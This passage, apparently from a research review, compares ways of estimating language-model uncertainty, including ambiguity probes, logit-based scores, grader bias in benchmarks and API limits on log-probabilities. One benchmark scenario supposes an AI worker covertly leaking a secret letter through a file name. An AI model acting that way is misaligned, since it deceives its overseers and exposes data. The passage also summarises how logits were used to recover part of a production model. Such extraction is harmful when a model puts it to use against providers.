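Most of the scores are close to guessing, and sampling again makes little difference. The worst result was for mean token entropy with Llama 3.1 8B, which was usually higher for the clear questions than for the ambiguous ones. The example of the primes doesn't cover this kind of failure, in which the question becomes ambiguous, the model picks an interpretation, and the output distribution hardly changes. Missing the ambiguity can make answers less accurate. When Liu and colleagues replaced the questions flagged by their probe with the clear originals, as if the user had supplied the missing details, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B on one set rose from 49% to 59%.

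The probe, which reads the hidden state at the end of the question, probably detects ambiguity less well than its near-perfect results suggest. One language model wrote all the vague versions, so they may share a style, and questions with details removed tend to be shorter. A probe could learn to detect these features rather than ambiguity. Staliūnaitė and colleagues raise a similar objection to another study that compared questions with explicitly disambiguated versions. On AmbigQA, where people labelled naturally occurring questions, similar probes reached only 0.71 to 0.73. That is still much better than the uncertainty scores, none of which exceeded 0.55 for the same model.

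### Tests with known probabilities

Most benchmarks record one or a few correct answers, but not how probability should be divided among them. For games of chance, the correct probabilities are known. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model ten prompts with known odds, such as flipping a coin, rolling a die or picking a Shakespeare play, and recorded the token probabilities. Every answer was valid or partially valid. But when asked to flip a coin, both models gave "heads" a probability of about 1.0, with an entropy below 0.001 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. Telling the models that the coin was fair lowered the probability only to 0.998 or 0.999.

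Wording mattered more when GPT-4.1 was asked to choose a Shakespeare play. It gave its chosen play an average probability of 0.66, which fell to 0.20 when the prompt asked for a uniformly random choice. A uniform choice would give each play a probability of about 0.03. Both models could state the correct odds when the researchers discussed the scenarios with them. A model can therefore describe a distribution accurately and still generate answers from a very different one.

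The DeepSeek figures need some caution because the probabilities the service reported may not be the ones it sampled from. For the unspecified die roll, the model answered 4 in all five runs, although the average reported probability of that token was only 0.3. If the service had sampled from those probabilities, the chance of five 4s in a row would have been at most about 0.2%.

The coin result both supports and complicates the sceptic's example. A chat model asked for a prime below 10 might put nearly all its probability on 7, so its entropy would be low and there would be no false alarm. But low entropy then no longer suggests that there is only one good answer. The output distribution of these models reflects their tendency to favour a particular answer as much as it reflects the state of the world.

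Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, constructed harder cases with exact odds. They simulate three worlds and describe individual cases in short memos that leave out some of the facts. In one world, an AI worker may have leaked a secret letter by writing it into a file name, which it does in half of all cases. Suppose an auditor knows only that the secret is one of eight letters, and finds one of those eight at the critical position. If the worker leaked the letter, this was certain to happen. If not, a random letter would fall in the range with probability 8/26. The chance of a leak is therefore

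$$\frac{1}{1 + 8/26} = \frac{26}{34} \approx 0.76.$$

No amount of skill can turn this 0.76 into certainty, so the remaining uncertainty is purely aleatoric. The model's own error is the divergence between its probability and the true one. In another memo, about peer review, the true chance of acceptance is 0.86. A model that answered 0.60 would have an expected log loss of 0.57, of which 0.41 is unavoidable and 0.16 is due to the model's error. Ordinary benchmarks show only the outcome, accepted or rejected, so they can't separate these two parts for a single case.

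Dai and colleagues compared 16 models, each given 25 example memos with their outcomes. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in the other two worlds. More examples didn't always help. In peer review, GPT-5.6 Luna's average divergence rose from 0.20 with no examples to 0.41 with fifty. The researchers also estimated calibration within subgroups from finite samples of outcomes, and sampling noise put the estimate above zero even for the true probabilities.

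The benchmark scores probabilities that the models output as their answer, so it doesn't test token probabilities. Since each memo ends in a yes-or-no question, the same design could score the probability of the token "yes". That would show directly how much of a single-pass signal is error and how much reflects uncertainty in the outcome itself.

### The size of the logits

One reply to the sceptic is that probabilities discard useful information, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 13, 11 and 10, though the second set might come from a context that appeared far more often in training. The LogTokU method treats the size of the logits as a measure of evidence, so a large lead for the top token would indicate knowledge if the logits are large and a guess if they are small.

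Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, apply the idea to sampled answers. They group the samples by meaning, as semantic entropy does, but score a group by its average logit instead of its probability. For a group $G$ among $n$ samples,

$$U(G) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y \in G} \frac{1}{T_y}\sum_{t=1}^{T_y} z(y_t),$$

where $z(y_t)$ is the logit of the token written at position $t$ and $T_y$ is the length of the answer. A lower value means more confidence.

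The Semantic Energy paper tests its method on questions where all the samples agree, which semantic entropy can't handle. The results imply that when all of Qwen3 8B's samples agreed, about 44% of the answers were wrong on a set of Chinese questions and 25% on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so its AUROC is 0.50 by definition. Semantic Energy's AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.67 across two models and two sets of questions, so in these tests it separated confident errors from confident correct answers, but only weakly.

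Whether the size of the logits deserves the credit is another matter. A logit can be written as

$$z_i = \log p_i + \log \sum_j \exp(z_j),$$

so an average logit is the average token log-probability plus a term for the overall level. When all the samples agree in meaning, their token probabilities can still differ between one question and the next, and the first term alone might account for the result. Ma and colleagues compare their score only with semantic entropy. Comparing it with length-normalised probability on the same questions would isolate the second term, which is the one that matters for LogTokU's argument.

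There is also a theoretical reason for doubt, since pretraining gives the overall level of the logits no direct meaning. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss. The level could still correlate with familiarity because of how the network computes it. In the tests by Staliūnaitė and colleagues with Qwen3 14B, Semantic Energy had a PRR of 0.75 on TriviaQA, where the questions were mostly clear. That was well above semantic entropy at 0.64 but barely above sequence probability at 0.74. On AmbigQA, which has ambiguous questions, Semantic Energy was the worst of the three at 0.39, compared with 0.48 for sequence probability and 0.42 for semantic entropy.

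### Noise and geometry

Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty requires several distributions. A method called FLUE injects randomness into the network within a single pass to get these distributions without generating several answers. If small disturbances leave a prediction unchanged, the model's knowledge might be solid, but if they change it, the original confidence might have been accidental.

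Whether noise exposes confident errors depends on how stable they are, and the experiments by Simhi and colleagues give mixed evidence on this. Changing the prompt was enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one, which suggests that the knowledge is easily disturbed. But the confident errors also tended to recur when the prompt changed again, so some of them are quite stable. Noise also can't expose a falsehood that the model has learned as thoroughly as a fact. The dropout experiments on word problems don't settle the question, because they measured calibration over all answers, with several runs for each. A direct test would take only answers with high token probability and check whether noise changes the wrong ones more than the right ones.

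Another reply combines entropy with geometry, meaning the position of the hidden state among those of other questions or answers. Two questions with the same entropy could lie in different regions, one full of ambiguous questions and the other full of obscure ones. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested something close to this. They trained a classifier to predict whether a question is ambiguous, and then two error predictors, $E_u$ for clear questions and $E_a$ for ambiguous ones. If $\hat{a}$ is the predicted chance that the question is ambiguous and $x$ the uncertainty score, the combined prediction is

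$$\hat{c} = (1 - \hat{a})\,E_u(x) + \hat{a}\,E_a(x).$$

The paper doesn't make entirely clear what the classifier takes as input. It apparently uses hidden states, since on AmbigQA it performed about as well as hidden states alone and far better than any single uncertainty score. The table gives the PRR for Qwen3 14B with no information about ambiguity, with the true labels, and with the predicted labels $\hat{a}$. "Iterative prompting" is a score designed to isolate epistemic uncertainty by asking the model again with its earlier answers in the prompt.

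| Score | AmbigQA: alone | AmbigQA: true labels | AmbigQA: predicted | TriviaQA: alone | TriviaQA: true labels | TriviaQA: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| All six together | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

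The predictions often help more than the true labels do. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more informative than a yes or no. That can hardly explain the result for iterative prompting on TriviaQA, where the true labels added nothing and the predictions nearly tripled the PRR. The classifier's output must contain information about errors that has little to do with ambiguity. (The "true" labels for TriviaQA come from another language model, so they are imperfect too.)

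Combining hidden states with an uncertainty score therefore seems to improve error prediction, but this isn't good evidence that the method can tell a model's ignorance apart from a question having several valid answers. For sequence probability, which is closest to a single-pass signal, the gain is only 0.02 to 0.03. For AmbigQA and TriviaQA, the researchers also chose their settings on the same questions they used to report results, which favours the versions with more parts to adjust. The method addresses false alarms on ambiguous questions. A clear question with a confidently wrong answer would go to the predictor for clear questions, which has learned that low uncertainty usually means a correct answer.

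## Whether the benchmark comparisons can be trusted

Nearly every AUROC and PRR for an uncertainty score depends on an automatic grader that marks each answer right or wrong. People can mark a few hundred answers, but benchmarks contain thousands, so researchers use software to compare each answer with a reference. When the grader makes mistakes, an uncertainty score gets a better result if it also predicts those mistakes.

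The oldest graders count shared words. ROUGE-L, which was designed for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. Recall is that sequence's share of the reference, precision is its share of the answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean. In an example from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a model says in a twelve-word sentence that Jane Austen published *Pride and Prejudice* in 1813. The reference is "1813", so recall is 1, precision is 1/12 and F1 is 0.15. Researchers commonly require an F1 of 0.3 or 0.5 to count an answer as correct, so this correct answer is marked wrong. If the reference is "24 episodes", the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 and passes at the 0.3 threshold.

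When the reference is a single word, a correct answer of $n$ words has an F1 of $2/(n+1)$. With a cut-off of 0.3, every correct answer longer than five words is marked wrong.

Newer graders compare the meaning of the answer with that of the reference. Some measure the similarity of vectors that represent the two texts. Others, called model judges, use a language model to decide whether the answer matches the reference. AlignScore is a smaller model trained specifically to check whether two texts agree.

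### Random errors and shared errors

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out how a grader's errors affect AUROC. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, their result simplifies to

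$$\text{measured AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (a + b - 1)\big(\text{true AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big).$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 appear as 0.74 and 0.66. The better score still ranks higher, unless sampling noise reverses the order.

Random grading errors lower the measured AUROC more when most answers are right. Suppose 90% of answers are right and the grader misjudges one answer in ten at random. Half of the answers it marks wrong are then right, and a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.65.

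Grading errors that correlate with the score are worse, because they can change the ranking. Here are eight invented answers, with a grader that marks long correct answers as wrong.

| Words in answer | Really correct? | Grader's verdict | Useful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | right | 0.90 |
| 3 | no | wrong | 0.65 |
| 4 | no | wrong | 0.30 |
| 5 | yes | right | 0.60 |
| 12 | yes | wrong | 0.80 |
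| 14 | no | wrong | 0.40 |
| 16 | no | wrong | 0.20 |
| 20 | yes | wrong | 0.70 |

A score that just gives shorter answers higher confidence has a true AUROC of 0.50, and the useful score has 0.94. When the grader's verdicts are used as the labels, the length score rises to 0.83 and the useful score falls to 0.75, so the benchmark ranks the two scores in the wrong order. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't correct the ranking.

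Santilli and colleagues use the term mutual bias for cases where the same factor affects both the grader and the uncertainty score. Length can be such a factor for sequence probability, which falls with every extra token. Rare words might also bias both, by lowering token probabilities and reducing overlap with the reference. A trained detector can learn the grader's mistakes directly if the same grader supplies its training labels.

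### Changing only the grader

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four question sets and four models of about 7 billion parameters, using seven correctness measures. They told the models to answer in one brief but complete sentence, which does not suit measures designed for answers of one or two words. The ranking of the methods changed with the correctness measure, and sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes changed position a lot.

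Answer length alone was competitive with the real uncertainty methods when word-overlap or vector-similarity metrics graded the answers, but it came last when models judged them. To check which graders were reliable, the researchers had four people mark each of 450 answers. The prompted judge and AlignScore agreed best with the human marks, followed by ROUGE-L recall when it required the whole reference. That version of ROUGE-L ignores extra words, so it can also pass an answer that lists several candidates.

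*The Illusion of Progress* made a similar comparison with two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three question sets. The graders were ROUGE-L, with a cut-off of 0.3, and GPT-4o mini. The table gives the average AUROC for prompts without worked examples.

| Score | Llama: ROUGE-L | Llama: judge | Mistral: ROUGE-L | Mistral: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
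| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Length beats both methods on both models when answers are scored with ROUGE-L. With the judge's scoring, it loses to both on Llama but still beats perplexity on Mistral. The scoring errors behind this difference are large. On one set of search questions, Mistral's accuracy was 7.8% under ROUGE-L and 39.0% under the judge. Adding five worked examples to the prompt, which encourages short answers, narrowed the gap to 20.9% against 35.8%.

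The paper's best-known figure is a 45.9% drop in perplexity's AUROC on those questions, from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is calculated relative to the lower number; relative to the original, the drop is 31%. The AUROCs themselves may also be misleading. Twelve of the results without worked examples lie between 0.50 and 0.52 and none lies below 0.50, which would be unlikely if the researchers had fixed the direction of each score in advance. They may have reversed scores that came out worse than chance. If so, an AUROC of 0.852 could mean that ROUGE-L mostly marked answers with low perplexity as wrong. This would fit the negative correlation between perplexity and length that the paper reports for Mistral.

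Researchers can also make their own method look better, even by accident, through their choice of grader. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. They counted how often each of 14 scores reached the top three on question-answering benchmarks, first with results averaged over several model judges and then with the grader most favourable to that score.

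| Score | Averaged judges | Most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Greedy sequence probability (G-NLL) | 38% | 69% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |

### The limits of model judges

The evidence favours model judges over word overlap for short answers, but some of it is weaker than it sounds. *The Illusion of Progress* had people mark 200 answers, and their agreement with the judge was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance, compared with 0.14 for ROUGE-L. However, the researchers chose answers on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed, so the figures describe difficult cases rather than a typical benchmark.

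The human raters in the Santilli study decided whether an answer meant the same as the reference, and were told to ignore their own knowledge. If a reference is out of date, the raters and the judge will make the same mistake. Their agreement shows that the judge is good at matching answers to references, but is little evidence that the references are true.

Judges can also share errors with the methods they grade. If the same model judges an answer and supplies the uncertainty score, the model's errors affect both. Santilli and colleagues suggest a less obvious case, in which writing style affects both the judge's verdict and the method's estimate of confidence.

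A judge's verdict can change with its prompt, its underlying model or a repeat run. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a method's measured AUROC could reach 0.04 with a single judge, and that averaging over four judges roughly halved it. Many leads in this field are between 0.01 and 0.03. Some of the variation shifts all the methods' scores together, so the difference between two methods is probably more stable than either score. But a lead of 0.01 under one judge is still weak evidence that one method is better than another.

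### Length and the summary problem

Answer length is partly a real signal of error. Even with averaged judges, it ranked in the top three in 31% of Ielanskyi and colleagues' comparisons, yet it came last in the Santilli study. The instruction to write one sentence may explain the difference, since it makes answers vary less in length. Models do seem to write longer answers when they are wrong, so the first-token study checked its score against length, but many studies don't.

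Sequence probability and perplexity use the same token probabilities and differ only in how they handle length, so comparing them shows how much that can matter. In an earlier version of the RAUQ paper, Vazhentsev and colleagues report that on summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, sequence probability had a PRR of 0.129 and perplexity had a PRR of −0.311, which is worse than random. For the other three models, sequence probability scored between 0.17 and 0.35 and perplexity between −0.13 and −0.30.

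About 70% of the gap for Llama comes from the XSum news summaries. Perplexity had a PRR of about −1.0 there and sequence probability about −0.07, so neither was useful. The gap also looks much smaller when measured by AUROC, which is 0.53 for sequence probability and 0.42 for perplexity over all three summary sets.

One possible explanation is that the longer summaries were worse. Sequence probability would then gain from penalising them, and so would RAUQ, which the researchers ran on summaries at the setting where its uncertainty grows most with length. RAUQ's PRR was 0.375. But in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found that the quality of Gemma 2 9B's summaries on XSum rose slightly with length. On the same dataset, Llama 3.1 8B's uncertainty rose with length when measured by sequence probability and fell when measured by perplexity, as expected. If Llama's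 summaries also improved with length, perplexity should have had the advantage.

The texts may be responsible. The models in the RAUQ test were pretrained models that received no worked examples and could write up to 128 tokens for a summary that needs about 30. Such a model may finish the summary and then repeat itself. Repetition is easy to predict, so it lowers perplexity while making the summary worse. This is a guess that could be checked by reading the summaries with the lowest perplexity.

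The later version of the RAUQ paper makes the result harder to interpret, because length-normalised probability beats sequence probability on summaries in that version. For Llama on XSum, length-normalised probability has a PRR of 0.37, whereas its inverse, perplexity, had a PRR of about −1.0 in the earlier version. Both versions name the same model and dataset, so the prompts, the generated texts or the grading presumably changed. Any claim that one score is better on summaries therefore needs to specify all three.

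Vashurin and colleagues propose a correction for length. They fit a straight line that predicts uncertainty from the number of tokens and keep only what the line doesn't explain:

$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - (\alpha\,|y| + \beta),$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the output. If answers of 20 tokens usually have an uncertainty of 3.0 and this one has 3.4, the corrected score is 0.4. That suits translation, where they found little connection between length and quality. In school mathematics, longer solutions really are wrong more often, and removing the whole trend would throw away useful information. For such tasks they use labelled examples to estimate the trend in quality and add it back. They report that the correction improves even scores that already divide by length.

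Normalisation doesn't always matter this much. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) tried it in a sampling score for models that handle images as well as text and found small changes in no consistent direction.

### One answer or several

The largest attempt at a common test is the LM-Polygraph benchmark. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, implemented about thirty methods in one software library. They tested the methods that need a model's internals on question answering, summarization and translation, using two pretrained models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. In a separate test that scored individual claims in biographies in four languages, claim-conditioned probability (CCP) was best or tied for best.

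The project's first paper, *LM-Polygraph* (2023), ranked sequence probability highly, and Santilli and colleagues suspect that length bias in the grading inflated this result. The later benchmark relies mainly on AlignScore, a translation grader called COMET and exact accuracy. Sequence probability was still among the five best methods on questions, so length bias can't fully explain its success. On summaries and translations, methods that compare several samples did best. Most methods based on token probabilities scored near or below zero on summaries.

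The table gives the PRR by output length. DegMat samples several answers and uses an entailment model to measure how much they support one another.

| Characters | Sequence probability | Perplexity | CCP | Semantic entropy | DegMat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
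| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Single-pass scores beat other methods on the shortest outputs and fall far behind them on the longest, but the task changes along with the length. Many of the shortest outputs must be multiple-choice letters, where samples can't differ much, and many of the longest are probably worked solutions to mathematics problems.

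DegMat's lead may also be partly due to the grader, AlignScore. AlignScore was trained partly on entailment, the same task that DegMat's helper model performs, so the two could make the same mistakes. The translation results fit this suspicion. The sampling methods that use entailment were clearly best when graded by AlignScore, but there was no clear winner under COMET, and the simplest token-probability scores were best for Mistral. COMET has its own biases, though, so this difference doesn't prove that AlignScore is biased toward methods that use entailment.

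This table compares the two approaches across studies. Each row pairs the best score obtained without training from one answer's token probabilities with the best score obtained from several answers.

| Study and outputs | Grader | Measure | One answer | Several answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriel and Wang, short facts | model judge | AUROC | 0.820 | 0.793 |
| Aichberger and colleagues, phrases and sentences | word overlap or model judge | AUROC | 0.721 | 0.707 |
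| *The Illusion of Progress*, Llama, worked examples | model judge | AUROC | 0.784 | 0.773 |
| The same, Mistral | model judge | AUROC | 0.635 | 0.732 |
| Duan and colleagues, questions | word overlap | AUROC | 0.678 | 0.727 |
| Bouchard and colleagues, Python | running the code | AUROC | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Vazhentsev and colleagues, earlier version, all tasks | mostly AlignScore and COMET | PRR | 0.307 | 0.284 |
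| Vashurin and colleagues, 1–2 characters | mostly AlignScore | PRR | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| The same, 211–1,000 characters | mostly AlignScore | PRR | 0.36 | 0.64 |

For short answers, the two approaches often perform about equally well, and the differences between them are smaller than those that changing the grader can cause. Mistral is an exception, since sampling beat perplexity by almost 0.1, while the two were level for Llama under the same judge. Sampling has a clear advantage on long outputs and code. The Python result is particularly good evidence because running a program against tests doesn't reward short or conventional wording.

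The benchmark comparisons are less independent than they look, because several researchers worked on both the LM-Polygraph benchmark and RAUQ. Studies also use different baselines. The LM-Polygraph paper criticizes many of them for leaving out sequence probability and comparing new methods only with entropies, which are often easier to beat. Sampling methods vary just as widely in performance, with semantic entropy scoring 0.19 below DegMat on the longest outputs.

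Refusals can also bias a comparison. *The Illusion of Progress* counted them as wrong answers. When given worked examples, Llama refused 692 of 3,610 search questions, and these refusals made up more than a quarter of the answers marked wrong. Refusals tend to use stock phrases, so an uncertainty score could do better on the benchmark by picking up those phrases, even though a user can already see that the model has declined.

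Comparisons that use numbers copied from other papers are subject to all these differences at once. Van Dijk's attention probe, for example, was compared with figures from papers that used their own answers and grading. Liang and colleagues observe that papers often don't state their definition of correctness explicitly, and that researchers compare the results anyway.

### What a convincing comparison needs

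A benchmark comparison can be trusted only if every method scores the same answers to the same prompts, and the same grader judges those answers. The baselines should include sequence probability, length-normalised probability and answer length, which are easy to add. If a new score doesn't outperform answer length, the comparison doesn't show that the score measures uncertainty.

Researchers should check the grader against human judgments on a random sample that includes both long and short answers. Besides overall agreement, they should measure how often the grader marks correct answers wrong at different lengths and at different levels of the uncertainty score, because an error rate that changes with the score distorts rankings. Using several graders from different model families would reduce the noise, and at least one task should have answers that a program can check exactly.

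Researchers should report results separately for each length band and each dataset, and count refusals separately. Resampling the questions, as Gabriel and Wang did, gives an uncertainty range for the difference between two methods, which matters more than a range for each method. If researchers choose a cut-off, a layer, the direction of a score or any other setting by looking at results, they should run the final test on new questions.

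## Who can compute these signals and what they are worth in use

Even a score that outperforms all others is useless to a developer who can't get its inputs. Most of the studies so far used open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The strongest commercial models run on their makers' own servers, and a customer's program gets only what the interface returns.

| Signal | What it needs |
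|---|---|
| Sequence, length-normalised and minimum token probability | The log-probability of each token written |
| Margin, entropy production rate, HALT | The log-probabilities of the top 2 to 20 tokens at each position |
| CCP | The top ten, plus an entailment model |
| Exact token entropy | The probability of every token in the vocabulary |
| RAUQ, CSL, Lookback Lens | Attention weights |
| Hidden-state probes | Hidden states |

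Commercial interfaces that return alternative tokens give at most 20 per position, which rules out computing exact entropy, but the error is often small. If the $M$ missing tokens have a total probability of $r$, they add at most $r \log(M/r)$ to the entropy. With 200,000 missing tokens, that is 0.02 nats when $r$ is 0.001 and 2.8 nats when $r$ is 0.2. A program can calculate $r$ from the returned probabilities and use it to flag unreliable truncated entropy values. First-token confidence would need adapting to the 20-token limit, since Gabriel and Wang computed it from 100 tokens.

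### What the interfaces return

OpenAI's strongest models no longer return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* says to omit the log-probability settings from every request to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* rules out these settings whenever the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they never return log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can answer with reasoning turned off, and the restriction doesn't apply then.

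Where the feature works, a user can request up to 20 alternative tokens at each position, although the service may return fewer, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*. The log-probabilities cover only the visible message. OpenAI supplies the hidden reasoning in encrypted form so that a program can send it back in a later request. An outsider therefore can't average the log-probabilities over a whole chain of reasoning or look for the stretch where they are lowest.

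Under these rules, developers can still get log-probabilities when the model answers without reasoning first. An answer's token probabilities are most informative in this mode, because no chain of reasoning has already determined the answer. But that answer may differ from the one the developer wants to use, and on hard problems it will usually be worse.

Supported settings have also failed in practice. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token but gave a server error if the request asked for two or more alternatives. A later post reports that requests for 20 alternatives had started to work on GPT-5.4. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted a confidence score for classification labels got an empty list whenever the setting that forces answers into a fixed format was on. This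 failure matters because a short label in a fixed format is close to the ideal case for token probabilities.

Google promoted log-probabilities for Gemini but has since withdrawn them from some models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced the feature on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. Users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* then reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash had stopped returning log-probabilities through the ordinary interface overnight and without announcement, though one user could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Pro through Vertex AI. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* describes the same change on Vertex AI for preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro.

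In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer called J_Kvt asked Google whether the missing log-probabilities were a bug or a decision. Someone apparently on Google's staff replied that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* still describes a setting for 1 to 20 alternatives and lists no excluded models beside it, not even the 3.X models, so the description isn't evidence that Gemini 4 returns log-probabilities.

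Anthropic's public interface for Claude had no log-probability setting at all through 2025.

### Why companies might withhold them

The companies have said very little about why they don't provide log-probabilities. One of OpenAI's error messages reads that they "are not supported with reasoning models", but gives no reason. When a user called LossFunctionary, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, asked why Google's newer interface lacked them, the reply was that Google had simplified the interface to return a single best answer. That explains why a program can't get several candidate answers, but not why the one answer comes without its probabilities.

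Preventing copying is a plausible motive, though neither OpenAI's guides nor these replies mention it. Someone training an imitation can learn much more from a list of 20 probabilities than from the single token the model wrote. Log-probabilities can also leak part of the model itself. The logits are the final hidden state multiplied by a fixed matrix, so if the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, every possible set of 100,000 logits lies in a space of 4,096 dimensions. An attacker with enough sets of logits can work out that space. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used this method to recover the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

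A customer without log-probabilities can still sample several answers, although OpenAI's newer models require a separate request for each one. The customer can also run the finished text through an open model and read that model's probabilities, which measure how likely the text is under the open model rather than the one that wrote it. The companies can compute every signal in the table.

### The cost of attention maps

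Anyone with a model's weights can compute every signal, but some signals need much more memory than others. A probe on one layer at one position needs only a single vector, about 8 kilobytes for 4,096 numbers at two bytes each. Attention maps grow with the square of the text's length. For a 30,000-token text, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 461 billion attention weights, which would take more than 900 gigabytes to store at two bytes each.

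Fast attention routines such as FlashAttention never store the full attention map. They process the keys and values in blocks, add each block's contribution to a running average, and discard the weights. The output is the same, up to rounding, as that of a routine that stores the map. A method that needs the attention weights must therefore either use a slower routine that keeps them or compute them again.

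How much it has to recompute depends on the method. RAUQ needs only the weight on the preceding token, which is

$$a_{i,i-1} = \exp\!\Big(\frac{q_i \cdot k_{i-1}}{\sqrt{d}} - L_i\Big), \qquad L_i = \log \sum_{j \le i} \exp\!\Big(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\Big).$$

A fast attention routine already computes $L_i$ while producing its output. If the software returns $L_i$, each weight requires only one more query-key comparison. If it doesn't, computing a single weight at position 20,000 requires comparing the query with all 20,000 keys again, in every head the method uses. Lookback ratios and attention divergence depend on whole rows of the attention map, so they need most or all of the weights, though a custom routine could add them up as it computes them, without storing them.

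Overhead measured on short answers is therefore weak evidence about overhead on long ones. RAUQ's 0.3% was measured on answers that took just over a second to generate, and at that length even an inefficient way of getting the attention weights may add little time. If both timings use a routine that keeps the attention maps, the comparison also leaves out the time lost by not using a faster routine. For a reasoning model, a useful test would measure overhead against a fast routine on texts of tens of thousands of tokens.

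### Acting on a low score

The possible responses to a low score differ mainly in the consequences of a false alarm. An unnecessary search for a source takes a moment, an unnecessary human check takes someone's time, and an unnecessary refusal withholds a correct answer.

A cascade passes the questions a small model is uncertain about to a stronger model, and it saves money only if the uncertainty signal is cheap. If an answer costs 1 unit from the small model and 10 from the large one, and the system passes on 30% of questions, the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 10, or 4 units. If the small model needs ten extra samples to decide which questions to pass on, the average rises to 14 units, more than the cost of sending everything to the large model. OpenAI's rules still allow a cascade in which GPT-6 Luna answers first without reasoning and GPT-6.2 Astra takes the questions on which Luna is uncertain.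 The gain in accuracy depends on how well the large model answers the questions it receives, many of which will be hard for it too.

Bono, Belotti and Palmonari (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data*, tested using such a signal to direct human review. Entity linking means deciding which database entry a piece of text refers to, such as whether "Paris" in a table is the French capital or the city in Texas. They used 2,000 table cells, each with one correct Wikidata entry and most with at least 45 candidates.

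Their method samples repeatedly only during a warm-up, when the model answers each question ten times and the software computes the entropy of the ten answers. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, then learns to predict that entropy from the highest probability and the token entropy at each of the first ten tokens of a single answer. Nobody has to mark answers as right or wrong. Performance levelled off after 10% to 20% of the data, or 200 to 400 cells. For a job of 100,000 cells, a warm-up of 400 would bring the total to about 104,000 answers instead of a million.

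The predicted entropy was better than perplexity at detecting cells that the model usually got wrong, but worse than the real entropy computed from ten answers. For the two most accurate models, it did almost as well as the real entropy. The researchers then simulated a reviewer who corrects the most uncertain cells and never makes a mistake. Using predicted entropy to choose those cells worked much better than choosing them at random, especially when the reviewer could check only a few, and gave most of the improvement that ten answers gave.

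Adding information from the model's intermediate layers made a negligible difference when the method used the answer's tokens, but it helped substantially when the method used only the end of the prompt, before the model had generated an answer. So a customer who can see only output probabilities would lose almost nothing when the answer's tokens are available. However, the study computed entropy over the whole vocabulary and didn't test a list of only 20 token probabilities.

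The study also measured how many errors this kind of review can't catch. The table shows the percentage of cells for each outcome of the ten answers. TableLlama is a model trained specifically on tables.

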